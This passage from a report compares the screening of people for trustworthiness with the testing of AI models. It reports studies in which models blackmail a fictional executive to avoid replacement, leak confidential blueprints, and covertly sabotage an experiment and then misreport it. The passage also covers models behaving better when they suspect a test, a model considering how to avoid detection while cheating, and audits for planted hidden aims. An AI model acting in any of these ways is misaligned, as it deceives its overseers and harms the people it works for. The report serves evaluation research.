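Each model was run through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80, DeepSeek-R1 in 79, GPT-4o in 15, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. In a second scenario, the model did not face replacement, but a rival company that shared its goal asked for confidential blueprints. Every model leaked them in at least some runs, and five did so in all or nearly all.

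These rates do not estimate how often a model would blackmail someone at work. The researchers rewrote the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they removed honest alternatives, for instance by making the rest of the board unreachable. Ranking the models by these rates would also be unfair, because a scenario tuned on GPT-4o might have produced a different order.

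When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals in control runs, no model blackmailed anyone, although the compromising emails were still there. The only misconduct was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. The same model with the same access was thus harmless or dangerous depending on the situation, so testers will miss the dangerous behaviour if they don't think of the circumstances that produce it. Security clearance adjudicators also consider circumstances, asking about a person's debts as well as their character.

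### Models that suspect a test

The Krakow volunteers all knew they were taking a test. An AI model may or may not detect that it is being tested, and if it behaves better when it does, its results will overstate how well it normally behaves. Researchers have measured this evaluation awareness in several ways, none of them entirely satisfactory.

The simplest way to find out whether a model takes a scenario for a test is to ask it. Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario another 500 times with Claude Opus 4, instructing the model to consider first whether the situation was an evaluation or real. It classified the situation as an evaluation in 65 per cent of runs and as real in 21 per cent, and did not classify it in the rest. The model resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs it classified as real and 6.5 per cent of those it classified as an evaluation.

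This large gap suggests that a model that recognises a test may pass it without being safe. It does not prove this, because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Raising the question of whether the scenario was a test also seems to have changed the behaviour. Even in the runs it called real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often than it had when nobody mentioned evaluations (86 per cent or more).

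To avoid prompting the suspicion, researchers can count how often a model voices it unasked. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 newer models, using an invented research project at an AI company. Each model worked as a research agent whose managers had overruled its ethical objection to an experiment. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a data file with one full of zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the project leader asked pointed questions.

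Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did, although many of them openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the most suspicious, remarking in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be an evaluation. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These results show no sign that suspicion made the model behave better, but 20 runs are too few to reliably detect a moderate effect in either direction.

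Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are too few to rank models, and that they developed the scenario using only some of the models. A model that showed no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still commit it in as many as one run in seven. A model may also recognize the test without mentioning it.

Researchers can get around that by looking inside the model. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates some of Claude's internal activity into ordinary language. Its output suggested that two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, sometimes suspected a test without saying so in their answers. If so, counts like the 12 in 20 for Gemini should be read as minimums.

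### How later Claude models came to pass the blackmail test

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test, meaning it never blackmailed anyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released shortly before Haiku 4.5, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, and in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

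*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the kind of training. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail and two similar temptations. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

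They did equally well with a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. These conversations had little in common with the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its conduct. Training aimed directly at the test did not improve results on other assessments. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

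A hospital that sees only the perfect score cannot tell which kind of training produced it, so the hospital should ask the developer what the training contained and look for results on tests that were not used in training.

The blackmail test may also be less informative for newer models, because their training text may well include descriptions of it. The models in these experiments were trained on text gathered before Anthropic published the scenario. Anthropic says its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

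### Audits for planted aims

The blackmail experiment shows what a model does in one situation, but not whether an investigator could discover a hidden aim without knowing where to look. To test this, researchers plant an aim in a model without telling the investigator what it is.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. They trained some models on conversations in which an AI showed the behaviour, and others on invented documents describing it. The models tended to disclose their behaviours when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to.

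The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target at length and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. That tool wrote the openings of many different texts and had the target complete them outside the usual chat format, where the target's training not to confess had less effect.

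These results can stand beside those for people, with some care:

| Test | Guilty subjects caught | Innocent subjects wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph, comparison questions, pooled (Honts and colleagues) | 88% | 16% |
| Polygraph, simulated espionage screening (National Research Council) | about 85% | about 22% |
| Polygraph, concealed information, Krakow (Celniak and colleagues) | 15 of 17 | 2 of 17 |
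| Eye tracking, same volunteers (Celniak and colleagues) | 18 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| AI investigator, chat only (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 35.5% of runs | no innocent models among the 56 |
| AI investigator, best tool (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 58.0% of runs | no innocent models among the 56 |

The investigator had a harder task than a polygraph examiner, because it had to identify the hidden behaviour rather than only judge whether someone was lying. But it also started from the premise that there was something to find, as did the three examiners looking for a camera thief. It would presumably still produce ten suspicions if asked to audit an ordinary model, and even a successful run can contain nine wrong ones. A company deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how often an audit would judge a safe one unsafe, which success rates on models with planted aims don't measure.

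### Detectors that read internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these while the model gives honest and dishonest answers and look for a consistent difference between the two sets. A detector then scores a new answer by how strongly its activations show that difference. In principle, this method has an advantage over the polygraph, which can only record bodily signs, such as sweating, that may not accompany a lie.

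In *AuditBench*, tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best tools that only prompted it. On models trained on documents and then given the milder training against confession, five of the activation tools raised the investigator's success rate, on average, from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. One tool tried to push the model towards honesty by adding the difference between honest and dishonest answers to its activations. With that tool, the overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below the rate with chat alone.

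Sheshadri and colleagues partly blame the investigator, which often neglected a tool, failed to separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusions from it. A more capable investigator might learn more from the same readings. Several tools also took readings while the target answered 50 general questions, and a behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances may leave little trace in those answers.

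The evidence from real misconduct is more encouraging, but it is anecdotal. Graves reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that Anthropic's translation tool showed the model considering how to avoid detection. A reviewer who read only the model's output might have missed this. Graves gives no false-positive rate for the tool, and one success cannot establish how often a harmless model would produce an equally suspicious translation. When misconduct is rare, a detector would need a very low false-positive rate before anyone could act on its alarms alone.

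The National Research Council objected that no bodily response the polygraph measures is unique to lying, and a model's activations may have the same problem. A detector trained on examples of a model told to lie may partly detect that the model is following an instruction to pretend, and it could miss a model that deceives its users for a purpose of its own.

### When only the experimenter knows the truth

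Researchers can check the verdicts in these experiments because they know the facts of each case. In Krakow, the coordinator recorded who opened which envelope, so the examiner's answers could be scored. An AI auditor's answer can be compared with the aim that someone trained into the model. In the blackmail experiment, the researchers invented the company and recorded every email. An agency screening a network engineer has no such record to check its verdict against.

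AI researchers have one large advantage. The National Research Council wanted field trials with serious consequences that randomly assigned people to lie or tell the truth, but it thought the difficulties might be insurmountable, partly because people told to lie would be more likely to drop out. Models cannot drop out, and developers can train one copy of a model to pursue a particular aim, leave another copy unchanged, and test both as often as they like. They could therefore measure false positives far more thoroughly than polygraph researchers have.

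Researchers still cannot be sure that a planted aim resembles one that develops by accident. In *AuditBench*, the investigator with the best tool exposed 87 per cent of planted aims when researchers had planted them using documents and trained the model less rigorously to conceal them. The tool helped much less when they had planted the same aims using conversations, and hardly at all when they combined conversations with the stricter training against confession. Because the results depend so much on how an aim was planted, they are a poor guide to how often the tool would expose an aim nobody planted. A volunteer who copies out an exam paper in return for a tour of a laboratory may be just as poor a guide to someone who sells secrets for money. To find out how well a test detects real disloyalty, researchers have to track what the people and models that passed it go on to do.

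## Follow-up studies of whether screening predicts later conduct

In a follow-up study, researchers score people when they apply for a job, wait months or years, and compare the scores with what those people did. They usually report a validity coefficient, the correlation between score and later conduct, which is 0 if the test predicts nothing and 1 if it predicts perfectly. Unlike volunteers in a mock crime, the employees have real chances to steal, but the researchers cannot know for certain who stole.

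Employers mostly hire people who score well, so researchers never learn how the rejected applicants would have behaved. The scores they can study are also bunched together, which lowers the correlation between scores and later conduct. This problem is called range restriction. Ideally, an employer would test all applicants and hire without looking at their scores. A shop could do that, but an intelligence agency is very unlikely to clear people who failed screening just to study their later conduct, so most of the follow-up evidence comes from jobs such as retail.

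Many researchers use a quicker method, the concurrent study, in which they give the test and ask about misconduct at the same time. If someone writes that most people steal and admits a page later to having stolen, their answers are consistent, but this doesn't show that the test can predict later misconduct.

### The estimate of .41

The Pentagon's personnel security research centre commissioned a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) of integrity tests in general. Earlier meta-analyses had each covered a single test. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) pooled 665 validity coefficients covering 576,464 data points. Of the coefficients, 222 concerned job performance and 443 concerned misconduct, which included absenteeism, drug abuse, violence and theft. The journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*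 (1993), reported a now-famous correlation of .41 between applicants' scores and their supervisors' later ratings of their work.

That number comes from 23 coefficients and 6,674 applicants, little more than 1 per cent of the data. It is also an estimate of what the correlation would be if supervisors rated consistently and employers had not already turned away low scorers. Such corrections are reasonable, since inconsistent ratings are not a flaw in the test, but they make a large difference. Across all the studies that followed people over time and measured job performance, they raised the average correlation from .19 to .31.

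The corrected correlation with misconduct depended heavily on who reported the misconduct. It was .58 when people reported their own and .32 when the information came from records, supervisors or other outside sources. It was .99 among current employees who took an overt test and reported a broad range of misconduct at the same time. No questionnaire predicts behaviour that well, so the test and the misconduct reports in these studies presumably measured nearly the same thing.

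Ones and colleagues gave most weight to studies that tested applicants and later collected reports of their misconduct from other people. In those studies, overt integrity tests correlated .39 with misconduct in general, and personality-based tests .29. The correlation for theft alone was only .13. Undetected theft probably lowers that figure, because a thief who is never caught counts as honest. But even under a very pessimistic assumption about how well employers measure theft, the estimate rose only to .20.

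### The 2012 dispute

Two decades later, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence again in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, using stricter criteria for including studies. They kept 104 studies, about half of them by test publishers, and found much weaker relations between test scores and the outcomes they were meant to predict.

| What researchers compared test scores with | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
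|---|---|---|
| Job performance, all studies | .34 | .15 |
| Misconduct, all studies | .47 | .32 |
| Misconduct people reported themselves | .58 | .42 |
| Misconduct from other sources | .32 | .15 (employers' records), .11 (other people's reports) |

The columns are not quite comparable, because only the first is corrected for range restriction. That explains little of the gap between their figures for job performance, since the same correction would raise the .15 to about .18.

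The most awkward finding was that test publishers reported stronger prediction of job performance than other researchers did, with an average validity coefficient of .27 compared with .12. Publishers may have better data on their own tests, or they may be slower to release disappointing results. Ones and colleagues had checked for a similar reporting bias and found that published and unpublished coefficients hardly differed. Their check can't rule out that publishers withheld results, because a publisher can keep a poor result out of its technical reports as well as out of the journals.

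Ones and colleagues and a second group led by Harris each wrote a critique. Much of the argument was about which studies belonged in the analysis and which values to use in the statistical corrections. Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues replied in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that the disputed values made little or no difference. They had also checked the studies behind the 1993 paper that they could obtain, and only about 30 per cent met their standards. Some kinds of study that they had excluded gave suspiciously high correlations, up to .80 in studies that used the polygraph. A high correlation with a polygraph result shows that two tests agree, but it does not show that either predicts theft.

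The journal then published *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity* (Sackett and Schmitt, 2012), which compared the two analyses on the studies that matter most for hiring, those that followed applicants over time and did not rely on self-reports. Sackett and Schmitt concluded that the excluded studies, the statistical corrections, and chance variation in which studies existed were all unlikely to explain the difference. They could not determine what did, because neither side had documented every coefficient it used.

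The two sides' estimates are close on the results most relevant to an agency worried about serious betrayal. Ones and colleagues found a correlation of .13 between integrity test scores and independently recorded theft, and Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a correlation of .15 between scores and misconduct in employers' records. They disagree more about broad misconduct, such as lateness and rule-breaking, which matters much less to an intelligence service than to a hotel.

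### What .15 means for one applicant

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in conduct that is associated with variation in the score. A correlation of .15 gives about 2 per cent.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply to a shop, that 50 of them would commit serious misconduct if hired, and that the shop rejects the 200 with the worst scores on a screening test. If scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow bell curves with a correlation of .15, about 15 of the 50 fail the test, along with 185 people who would not have committed serious misconduct. An applicant who fails has a 7.4 per cent chance of being one of the 50, compared with 4.4 per cent for one who passes. If the correlation is instead .39, as Ones and colleagues estimated for overt tests and broad misconduct, 24 of the 50 fail and the shop wrongly rejects 176 people.

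A large employer might still find the test worth buying, because questionnaires are cheap and misconduct among its recruits falls from 5 to 4.4 per cent, but the result is very weak evidence about any particular applicant.

The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reviewed integrity tests in 1990. Ones and colleagues thought the review "short and somewhat superficial". They attributed to it the objection that the tests turn away many honest people because dishonesty is uncommon, and replied that this assumes the employer would otherwise hire everyone. If a shop has 1,000 applicants and only 800 places, it must reject 200 people anyway. Choosing those 200 at random would turn away about 190 people who would have behaved well, five more than using the test would.

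This answer works for a shop with more applicants than jobs, but not for most clearances. The network engineer already has a conditional job offer, and no quota forces the agency to refuse a fixed number of people like her, so each mistaken refusal adds to the total number of refusals. The answer doesn't work for AI models either, because a government deciding which models are safe to release has no fixed number of places to fill.

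### Lawyers' admission files and later discipline

Clearance adjudicators read files about people's pasts, so evidence on file-based screening is more relevant than evidence on questionnaires. American lawyers undergo a similar check, the character and fitness inquiry, before they can practise. *Rethinking the Character and Fitness Inquiry* (Levin, 2014) reports a study of Connecticut lawyers that compared information in their admission files with whether they were later disciplined.

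Some of the information predicted discipline, but Levin calls the effects "extremely low" and thinks it highly unlikely that anyone would be refused admission over so slight an increase in risk. Range restriction may partly explain the small effects, because the study could follow only admitted lawyers, and the applicants whom examiners refused may have had the most alarming files. Discipline is also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since a dishonest lawyer whose clients never complain may keep a clean record. Although the study covers only one profession in one state, it is closer to clearance work than most of the research on shop assistants.

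### Asking an AI model about itself

The equivalent study for AI models would test a model before release and count how often it misbehaves afterwards. Very few such studies exist. The two most direct come from the same group of researchers at OpenAI and date from mid-2026. Most other studies compare one test with another or examine whether tests resemble real use.

Some of that work resembles integrity testing, because it gives models questionnaires about how they tend to behave. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and gave both to 25 models. The models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour poorly, and often didn't even predict which models would show more of a trait than others. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) similarly found that models described their personalities consistently, but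 that for small and medium-sized models the descriptions matched behaviour in the expected way little more often than chance.

The questionnaires might be at fault. Most use the broad traits that psychologists use for people, and *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that such traits have limited power to predict specific behaviour anyway. To test this explanation, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) built a 100-item questionnaire around five traits drawn from the behaviour of AI models themselves. It compared the models' answers with how 151 people rated 2,500 samples of the models' output. Self-description matched behaviour on only one trait, verbosity. These results suggest that a hospital could ask a model how verbose it is, but should not rely on the model's account of its own honesty.

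All of these studies are concurrent, since the researchers observed the behaviour in tests too. People's answers about themselves at least have a modest relation to what employers later record.

### Safety benchmarks and ordinary use

Developers more often rely on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two widely used benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts covered a narrow range and differed measurably from ordinary queries. A model that passes could therefore behave quite differently in use, unless someone can justify an assumption linking the two. The comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from malicious real queries, which matters more for catastrophic misuse.

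Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks and concluded that a score is not a fixed property of a model. Two models with similar scores can behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

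Prediction is difficult partly because results depend on users as well as models. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a randomised healthcare trial and divided the gap between benchmark and real performance into two roughly equal parts, one concerning the task and the other concerning outcomes. Outcomes depend on how people behave when they use the model, which benchmarks cannot measure. People who build safety benchmarks know about such problems, but when Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*, they found no clear view of how to make results hold outside the test. Five interviews are too few to represent the field.

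### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

The most direct follow-up study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), used real prompts instead of invented ones. The researchers took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, cut each off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, the researchers tested it by running the same checks on real conversations with the new model. Since the prompts were real, the models took the conversations for tests about as rarely as they do in ordinary use.

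Across three releases, the forecast rates and the observed rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. This is not comparable to the .15 for integrity tests, because each of the 60 points behind the .91 is one kind of misbehaviour in one model, and some kinds are far more common than others in every model. Forecasting these rates is like predicting that more employees will arrive late than will embezzle, whereas an integrity test has to predict which employees will do these things.

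A harder test is to compare the simulation with the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall on the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more useful when behaviour changed, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate had moved by at least half. Across the releases studied, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84 per cent of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests also covered, it got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

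The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a pointless web search as though it were using a calculator. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, particularly in how tools behave, and estimate that a perfect copy of the live product would have kept every error for GPT-5.4 below about 2.5-fold. If so, engineers can fix much of the problem, but until they do, a hospital relying on such a forecast could be wrong by a factor of 20 about the one behaviour it cared about.

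Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, but they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before any of them had seen the results. They later corrected two errors that had both favoured their method. They published this history, including the results at each stage, and neither side in the integrity-test dispute disclosed as much. But the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot recheck the counts.

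The gap between test publishers and independent researchers is a reason to want such a check. OpenAI tested its own models with its own method, and a third OpenAI model did the grading. Using the same grader before and after release also creates a problem similar to that of self-reports. If GPT-5 Thinking misses some subtle kind of deception, it will miss it both times, and the forecast will look accurate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* warns that AI judges can agree with each other while differing from human raters.

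### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Researchers without access to a developer's logs can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations. For three recent models, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were wrong by a factor of about three on average.

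For each kind of misbehavior, they also ranked the five models by how often it occurred on WildChat and in real use. The average correlation between the two rankings was .57. This is the nearest thing yet to a validity coefficient for AI models, because it measures how well a test predicts which model will behave worse, as an integrity test's validity coefficient does for applicants. The correlation is well above .15, but each ranking covers only five models, all from one company.

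For misbehaviour connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for other misbehaviour. This is unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats, but it means the method is weakest for a model that searches a hospital's software for flaws or works on a classified network.

### Following a model and following a person

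Some obstacles to follow-up research on people largely disappear with AI models. A developer can give an old and a new model the same 100,000 conversations, whereas no employer can watch two applicants live through the same year. The developer can also test a model it has decided not to release, so range restriction need not hide how rejected models would have behaved. Developers can also keep complete logs, which no employer has of its staff's past conduct. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. Such logs help only if they are searched well, and an earlier, narrower search had missed some relevant transcripts.

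Even very large samples can miss the rarest failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to solve this by estimating how likely each prompt is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it doesn't do so when tested. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, and they used this pattern to forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. An agency cannot estimate an employee's probability of selling secrets this way, because it cannot rerun the person's career.

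Long-term follow-up is harder with AI models than with employees. Williams and colleagues drew on four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, and measured GPT-5.4's behaviour from one to three weeks after its release. An employer can follow a recruit for years, but a developer would probably replace a model several times in that period, so researchers would have to assume that their findings applied to its successors.

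The model's circumstances also keep changing. Developers change its standing instructions and connect it to new tools, and users find new uses for it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. They caution that their results provide little evidence about a model that gains substantially new powers. They also excluded business customers, programmers who build on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's coding product, so the study covers few of the settings in which an organisation would give a model sensitive access.

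Organisations that have their own logs can fill part of that gap. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how researchers checked whether the tests were realistic by rerunning, in a test environment, tasks that the institute's staff had given to an AI coding tool. During limited internal use of a model that works unsupervised for long periods, OpenAI found failures that its existing tests had missed. It built new tests from those failures and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures for the improvement. Anthropic's audits before release had not shown how badly its models might behave in the security tests, and the company says that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use.

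## What the records of screening programmes show

American agencies decide hundreds of thousands of clearance cases a year. Their counts of the outcomes show roughly how many people they refuse, but not how many of those refusals are mistaken.

### Why there is no single refusal rate

In fiscal 2017, ten American intelligence agencies denied between 0.0 and 5.9 per cent of new clearance cases, and revoked between 0.0 and 2.3 per cent of the existing clearances they reviewed. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* identifies the agencies only by number. Two years earlier, ODNI's *2015 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* had named seven of them:

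| Agency | Denials, fiscal 2015 | Revocations, fiscal 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| National Security Agency | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| National Reconnaissance Office | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 0.0% | 0.5% |

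The CIA's denial rate was 85 times the FBI's, but the FBI was not necessarily more lenient. ODNI explains that the FBI and the State Department may first check whether an applicant is suitable for federal employment. If the personnel office cancels the application at that point, no adjudicator sees it and nobody records a denial. Other agencies assess suitability as part of the clearance decision, so rejecting the same applicant there would count as a denial.

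Defense Department adjudicators make 89 per cent of federal clearance decisions, according to DCSA's *FY20 Year in Review* (2021). In fiscal 2021 they closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, a ratio of 0.22 per cent. Both counts come from their annual report, as quoted by Jones in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers.

That percentage understates an applicant's chance of refusal, because the 836,461 cases include decisions about civilian jobs and identity cards, and alerts about people who already hold clearances. According to DCSA's breakdown for the previous year, about 614,000 of 1,025,005 cases were new investigations at Secret or Top Secret level. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021), which drew on a records request, reports that the department denied or revoked 3,793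 clearances that year. That is 0.37 per cent of all cases, and would be only 0.62 per cent of the new investigations even if all 3,793 had involved new applicants.

Denials and revocations averaged about 5,657 a year from fiscal 2016 to 2019, and by 2021 they had fallen by two-thirds. Improved trustworthiness alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop in two years. In fiscal 2020, DCSA began testing the renewed use of conditional clearances, partly to avoid unnecessary refusal proceedings. These clearances give someone with a known problem access while automated checks monitor the problem. A change like this can reduce the number of denials and revocations even if people's behaviour stays the same.

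The agency's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Slides from DCSA (2021) break down about 2,500 clearance denials and revocations for contractors alone, more than the 1,810 for the whole department in the fiscal year that had just ended. The slides don't state what period they cover, which may explain the difference.

Some applicants drop out before a final decision. A contractor's employee who cannot get an interim clearance may lose the post, and the application then ends without a denial. The Defense Security Service, which handled interim clearances for contractors at the time, told Congress in October 2017 that it was still analysing how often this happened.

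### Debt as the leading ground

The same letter gives the grounds for 486 final decisions in 2017 to deny clearances to contractors' staff. Financial problems were a ground in 378 of them, or 78 per cent. Personal conduct, the guideline that covers lying on the questionnaire, was a ground in 102, drug use in 66, criminal conduct in 63, foreign influence in 33 and psychological conditions in 2. The numbers add up to more than 486 because some people were denied on more than one ground.

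Debt seems to have remained the most common reason for denying or revoking clearances. On DCSA's 2021 slides, financial considerations appear to be the largest category, with 1,823 denials and revocations. Hakamaa, a former background investigator, reviewed 627 more recent appeal cases and found that financial issues outnumbered all others combined.

The grounds are very different for people who already hold clearances. In fiscal 2017, the Defense Security Service suspended the clearances of 114 contractor employees while it looked into new information about them. Criminal conduct was a ground in 39 of those cases, and financial problems were a ground in only 6.

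This contrast may reflect how agencies get their information more than who is dangerous. Any investigator can find a debt by pulling a credit report, whereas a suspension usually follows a new event, such as an arrest. The initial screening may also have removed the people with the worst debts. Either explanation could be true even if debt were a poor predictor of betrayal. The network engineer who owes $70,000 faces the most common ground for refusal, but the denial figures don't help establish whether people like her sell secrets.

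### What the auditors found

ODNI stopped publishing denial rates soon after the 2017 edition of its annual report on clearances. Its *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) has every denial and revocation percentage blacked out, and Jones found no later edition. ODNI still collects statistics from agencies every quarter to oversee the clearance system.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked a sample of 305 of those statistics, from seven agencies, against the agencies' own case files. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) reports that 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, so 191, or 63 per cent, were unreliable. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50 per cent.

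The faulty statistics included those needed to calculate a denial rate. Six of the seven agencies had inaccurate or incomplete data on completed adjudications, which cover approvals, denials and revocations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions about contractors in one quarter, but its files showed 142. It had counted decisions from continuous vetting, which ODNI's instructions exclude.

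ODNI watches delays most closely, yet 36 of the 42 statistics on delays were wrong. Most of the errors came from one mistake at DCSA. Agencies are supposed to drop the slowest 10 per cent of cases and average the rest, but DCSA dropped the slowest 10 per cent again for each stage of the process. From 2020 to 2024, this made clearances look faster than they were, including in the Performance Accountability Council's public reports. DCSA says it has corrected the method for data from fiscal 2025 onwards, so the council's 2026 averages should not contain this error.

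GAO did not choose the seven agencies at random, so the 63 per cent is not an error rate for all federal clearance data, although those agencies report on more than 90 per cent of people with clearances. GAO could also have missed errors, because it passed any statistic that matched the case files, even if the files were wrong. In July 2026, GAO (2026) reported that ODNI had still not addressed the problem.

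ODNI officials told the auditors that they use the data to judge progress only on timeliness. GAO considered the programme's overall goal, to establish and maintain a trusted workforce, too broad to measure results against. ODNI therefore has an imperfect measure of how fast it clears people, but no comparable measure of whether it clears the right ones.

### Refusals without outcomes

Even accurate statistics would not show how many refusals were mistaken. Suppose an agency refuses 500 of 10,000 applicants, and ten years later the FBI catches one of the other 9,500 selling secrets. The agency still cannot tell how many of the 500 would have been trustworthy, because they never had any secrets to keep or sell. All 500 refusals may have been mistaken, or none. The applicants' later lives provide little evidence either way. A refused engineer might work blamelessly at a bank for thirty years,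 but no foreign intelligence service would have had the same reason to approach her there.

The arrest does not show how many false negatives there were either. Others among the 9,500 may be selling secrets undetected, and the agency's record looks better when they are good at hiding it. The arrest may not even reflect a screening error, since someone who was loyal when cleared can change years later.

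Some of the benefit of screening also goes uncounted, because a would-be spy who never applies for fear of the investigation does not appear in any statistic. No one can therefore use the records to disprove an agency's claim that its programme deters people, or critics' claim that it refuses the innocent.

Agencies check whether their decisions follow the guidelines. In fiscal 2020, DCSA's quality team reviewed 1 per cent of national security cases and found 97.3 per cent of them satisfactory, above its target of 95 per cent. This suggests that adjudicators apply the guidelines fairly consistently. But if the guidelines are poor predictors of trustworthiness, a decision can pass the review and still be wrong about the person.

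Interim clearances come a little closer to a real test, because an early decision can be compared with a later one based on a full investigation. All 486 contractors' employees who were refused clearance in 2017 had earlier received an interim decision. The Defense Security Service had refused interim clearance to 321 of them, so the early check caught 66 per cent of the people whom the full process later rejected. It had granted interim clearance to the other 165, 151 of whom had hidden something that the first database searches did not find. One man had not disclosed a charge of raping a child, later reduced to a misdemeanour, and an investigator discovered it only by checking with local police.

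The 66 per cent resembles a sensitivity, but it measures agreement with the final decision rather than with people's later conduct. The letter also omits the number of people who failed the quick check and then passed the full investigation, who would be the interim stage's false positives.

### The Energy Department's polygraph programme

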